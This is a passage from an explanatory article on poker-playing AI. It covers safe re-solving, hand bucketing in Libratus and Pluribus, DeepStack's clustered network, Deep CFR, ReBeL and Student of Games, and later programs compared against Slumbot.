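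In theory, re-solving one part of a game on its own can also produce a strategy that an opponent can exploit. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors in turns, with the first player's choice hidden from the second. In equilibrium, the first player chooses each option a third of the time. If a program re-solves the second player's decision on that assumption, every choice earns 0 on average, so the program may return a strategy of always playing rock. The first player can then switch to paper and win every time.

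Safe re-solving prevents this by adding an option to the game being solved. With each possible hand, the opponent can either continue or take the amount that hand would earn against the blueprint. In the example, the first player can take 0 whether they chose rock, paper or scissors. If the second player always plays rock, a first player who chose paper would continue and win 1. To hold all three choices to 0, the solver has to make the second player play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each.

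Ganzfried reports that an early method with a guarantee performed worse in practice than Claudico's method, which had none. Two years later, Libratus showed that safe re-solving could work very well.

### Libratus and Pluribus: buckets for later rounds

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's no-limit program Libratus kept all non-equivalent hands separate before and on the flop. In its blueprint, it sorted the 55 million turn hands into 2.5 million buckets and the 2.4 billion river hands into 1.25 million. During play, Libratus replaced that part of the blueprint by re-solving the rest of the game from the turn onwards without card buckets. If the opponent chose a bet size missing from its current solution, it solved again with that bet included.

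The lossy buckets therefore affected Libratus's play only indirectly. They influenced the blueprint's estimates of what would happen on the turn and river, which affected its decisions on the first two rounds. They also affected the values that safe re-solving used for the opponent's alternative.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top professionals and won by 147 mbb/g. Brown and Sandholm's 2018 paper on the program also compares it with Baby Tartanian8, the bucketed program that won the 2016 competition. Libratus's blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 8 ± 15 mbb/g, while Libratus with re-solving won by 63 ± 28. Much of the improvement over earlier bucketed programs therefore came from re-solving rather than from a better blueprint.

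Libratus used about 25 million core-hours, roughly half of them for experiments and evaluation, and needed a supercomputer during the match.

Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's 2019 program for six-player no-limit hold'em, needed far fewer computing resources. Its blueprint had just 200 buckets on each round after the first. A 64-core server computed it in eight days, using 12,400 core-hours and less than 512 gigabytes of memory. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors. It searched only a limited distance ahead and used lossy buckets only for betting rounds after the current one.

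Pluribus won 48 mbb/g over 10,000 hands against five professionals, with a standard error of 25. This shows that a program can win with a very coarse blueprint if it searches well during play. The result does not measure how exploitable Pluribus was. In a game with more than two players, even an exact equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a player against losses.

### DeepStack: clustered hands inside a network

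DeepStack, a no-limit program from a team led by the University of Alberta, re-solved at each of its decisions rather than using a bucketed strategy for the whole game. It looked only a limited distance ahead. Where it stopped, a neural network used the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges to estimate how much each possible hand was worth.

According to the DeepStack paper, which Moravčík and colleagues published in 2017, the program sorted hands into 1,000 clusters and gave the network the total probability of each cluster rather than of each hand. The network returned a value for each cluster, which the program converted back into values for individual hands. To train the network for the turn, the team generated and solved ten million random turn situations.

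*Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* lists potential-aware clustering as a critical component of DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus. But DeepStack used the clusters to make its network's task smaller, whereas ordinary buckets force a player to use the same strategy for different hands. A poor cluster could still produce wrong values, which could lead to wrong decisions.

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 492 mbb/g. This margin can't be compared directly with Libratus's 147 because the two programs faced different opponents, and only eleven of DeepStack's completed the 3,000 hands they were asked to play. Local best response gives a better comparison with bucketed programs, although it can miss weaknesses. It won thousands of mbb/g against those programs but lost more than 350 mbb/g to DeepStack.

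### Replacing the table

Deep CFR, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the solver's tables with neural networks. One network estimates the regret for each action from the cards and the betting. Regret matching then turns these estimates into a strategy, as in ordinary CFR. A second network learns the average strategy.

The network has no fixed groups of hands. It uses the same weights for all hands, so learning about one hand changes its estimates for others. Ideally, it learns from the results which hands to treat alike. It can also generalise wrongly, and designers can't limit the error simply by checking which hands share a bucket.

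*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) describes a way to train such a network without keeping samples from every iteration. The new network learns to predict the old network's estimate plus the latest regret:

target for R(I, a) = old estimate of R(I, a) + new sampled regret

If the old estimate for calling is 5 and the new sample is 2, the target is 7. The program can then discard the sample. A table would store this sum exactly, but a network's errors can carry over from one iteration to the next.

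The Deep CFR paper reports strong results in limit hold'em compared with bucketed solvers, but it is less clear that CFR is the best way to train a network. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph et al., 2026) compared deep learning methods by their exact exploitability in five large games. In more than 7,000 training runs, methods based on CFR did not outperform generic policy gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards actions that earned more.

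### ReBeL and Student of Games

ReBeL, a 2020 program from Facebook's AI researchers, combines a neural network with search during both training and play, whereas Pluribus searched only during play. Meta AI explains that the methods used in chess do not carry over directly to poker because a good chess move is equally good however often a player makes it, while a bluff loses value if used too often, as opponents learn to call.

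ReBeL therefore evaluates a public belief state, which consists of the public information and the probability that each player holds each possible private hand. The program plays against itself, solves a small part of the game at each step, and trains its network on the results. The network replaces the blueprint for estimating what happens later, so ReBeL needs no bucketed solution of the whole game. NVIDIA's *Facebook's AI Model Outmatches Competitors in Poker* reports that training used 90 machines with eight graphics processors each, and 1,750 rounds of 2.56 million examples.

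*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) compares ReBeL with tabular CFR in turn endgame hold'em, a smaller version of no-limit hold'em. ReBeL was about as exploitable as tabular CFR after 125 iterations on the full game; top poker programs typically use 100 to 1,000. In several versions of Liar's Dice, tabular CFR did better than ReBeL for the same number of iterations. However, ReBeL's network still works when the game is too large for a table.

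In full no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/g and Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/g. It also beat Dong Kim by 165 mbb/g over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69 mbb/g. It averaged less than two seconds per hand and never took more than five seconds for a decision.

Student of Games, which Schmid and colleagues published in 2023, uses a similar combination of self-play, search and a network that evaluates ranges. It gradually extends its search towards the most promising lines of play. The same algorithm learned chess, Go, Scotland Yard and poker, but it beat Slumbot by only 7 mbb/g. Its main contribution was that it worked in such different games without anyone having to design features for grouping poker hands.

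### Have learning methods overtaken Libratus?

Fu and colleagues argued in 2025 that deep learning methods had made progress but had not surpassed Libratus. One reason they give is that a network has to learn both how to represent hands and how to play them from the results of play alone. A bucketed solver starts with a ready-made description of each hand and only has to find the strategy.

Nobody has published a match between Libratus and these newer programs, so they can only be compared indirectly. Against Baby Tartanian8, Libratus won by 63 mbb/g and ReBeL by only 9, which supports Fu and colleagues. ReBeL had the larger margin against humans, but over far fewer hands and against a single player.

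Slumbot has been a more common opponent. Kubíček and colleagues call it the strongest available bucketed program that doesn't re-solve. The table includes EVPA, the method described earlier that builds new buckets during play, and VRPO, a learning method from *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

| Program | Year | Searches during play | Win against Slumbot (mbb/g) |
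|---|---|---|---|
| ReBeL | 2020 | Yes | 45 |
| Student of Games | 2023 | Yes | 7 |
| EVPA, 2 seconds of solving | 2025 | Yes | 100 ± 68 |
| VRPO | 2026 | No | 33 ± 19 |

These figures aren't a reliable ranking of the programs, because Slumbot has changed over the years and the margins of error are large. VRPO is the most direct challenge to Fu and colleagues' explanation. After about 63 hours of training on four graphics cards, it finished ahead of Slumbot over a million hands without any search during play, though the paper says the win was not decisive.

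Kubíček and colleagues' 2026 program, another challenge to bucketed solvers, trained for four days and used no card buckets, fixed bet sizes or re-solving. Local best response, which tests how exploitable a program is, lost 1,623 ± 159 (apparently in mbb/g) to the final version. It had won thousands of mbb/g from an earlier version of Slumbot.

Both results came after Fu and colleagues made their claim. They show that a network can learn to represent hands and play them well enough to match a strong bucketed program, but not that it can beat Libratus. Libratus's success is weak evidence that buckets work better than learning, because its blueprint alone did no better than Baby Tartanian8 and its re-solver used no card buckets.

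### Where buckets are still useful

Buckets remain useful for blueprints, which still have to cover the whole game, and can also help programs that have only a few seconds to re-solve. Li and Huang point out that earlier programs often used the same precomputed buckets in every subgame, although a hand's value depends on the earlier betting. A bottom pair may be a good hand on the river if both players have checked throughout, but a poor one if the pot has grown large. EVPA therefore computes new buckets for each subgame.

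In matches against a replica of DeepStack, EVPA won by 930 ± 23 mbb/g when both programs were limited to ten million visits to information sets. Its lead fell to 202 ± 31 with a hundred million visits and 82 ± 60 with a billion. Buckets account for only part of this lead, because EVPA also removes actions that look bad. But the shrinking lead fits the earlier finding that buckets help most when computing time is short.

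Faster solvers reduce the need for lossy buckets. In a 2026 paper, Li and Huang test their parallel version of CFR on a game tree with two million information sets and more than a billion possible histories. Without lossy buckets, an iteration on the flop takes 54 milliseconds, so about 92 fit in five seconds. With 50 buckets, an iteration takes 19 milliseconds, so about 257 fit. The buckets cut the number of separate hands about 24-fold, from 1,176 to 50, but the program runs only 2.8 times faster, probably because some of the work, such as estimating values with the neural network, doesn't shrink in proportion.

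They trained that network with the method from their TurboReBeL paper, where they claim a 250-fold speedup in learning in the title. Faster training would make it easier to replace bucketed blueprints with networks.

The case for buckets is stronger in pot-limit Omaha, where each player receives four private cards. There are 270,725 private hands, about 204 times as many as in hold'em, and Li and Huang consider lossy grouping necessary at that size.

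Study software for human players makes similar choices. PioSOLVER, a commercial program, solves two-player hold'em from a chosen flop without bucketing hands. The user supplies the ranges and bet sizes, which keeps the problem small enough to solve. MonkerSolver also handles Omaha and preflop play, and groups hands into buckets to save memory. Newer products can add search to a precomputed strategy, called a blueprint. Poker Skill's *Public-Belief Real-Time Search for Production Poker AI* (2026) describes an engine that starts with a blueprint, estimates the opponent's range from the betting, then runs a short search to refine its advice.
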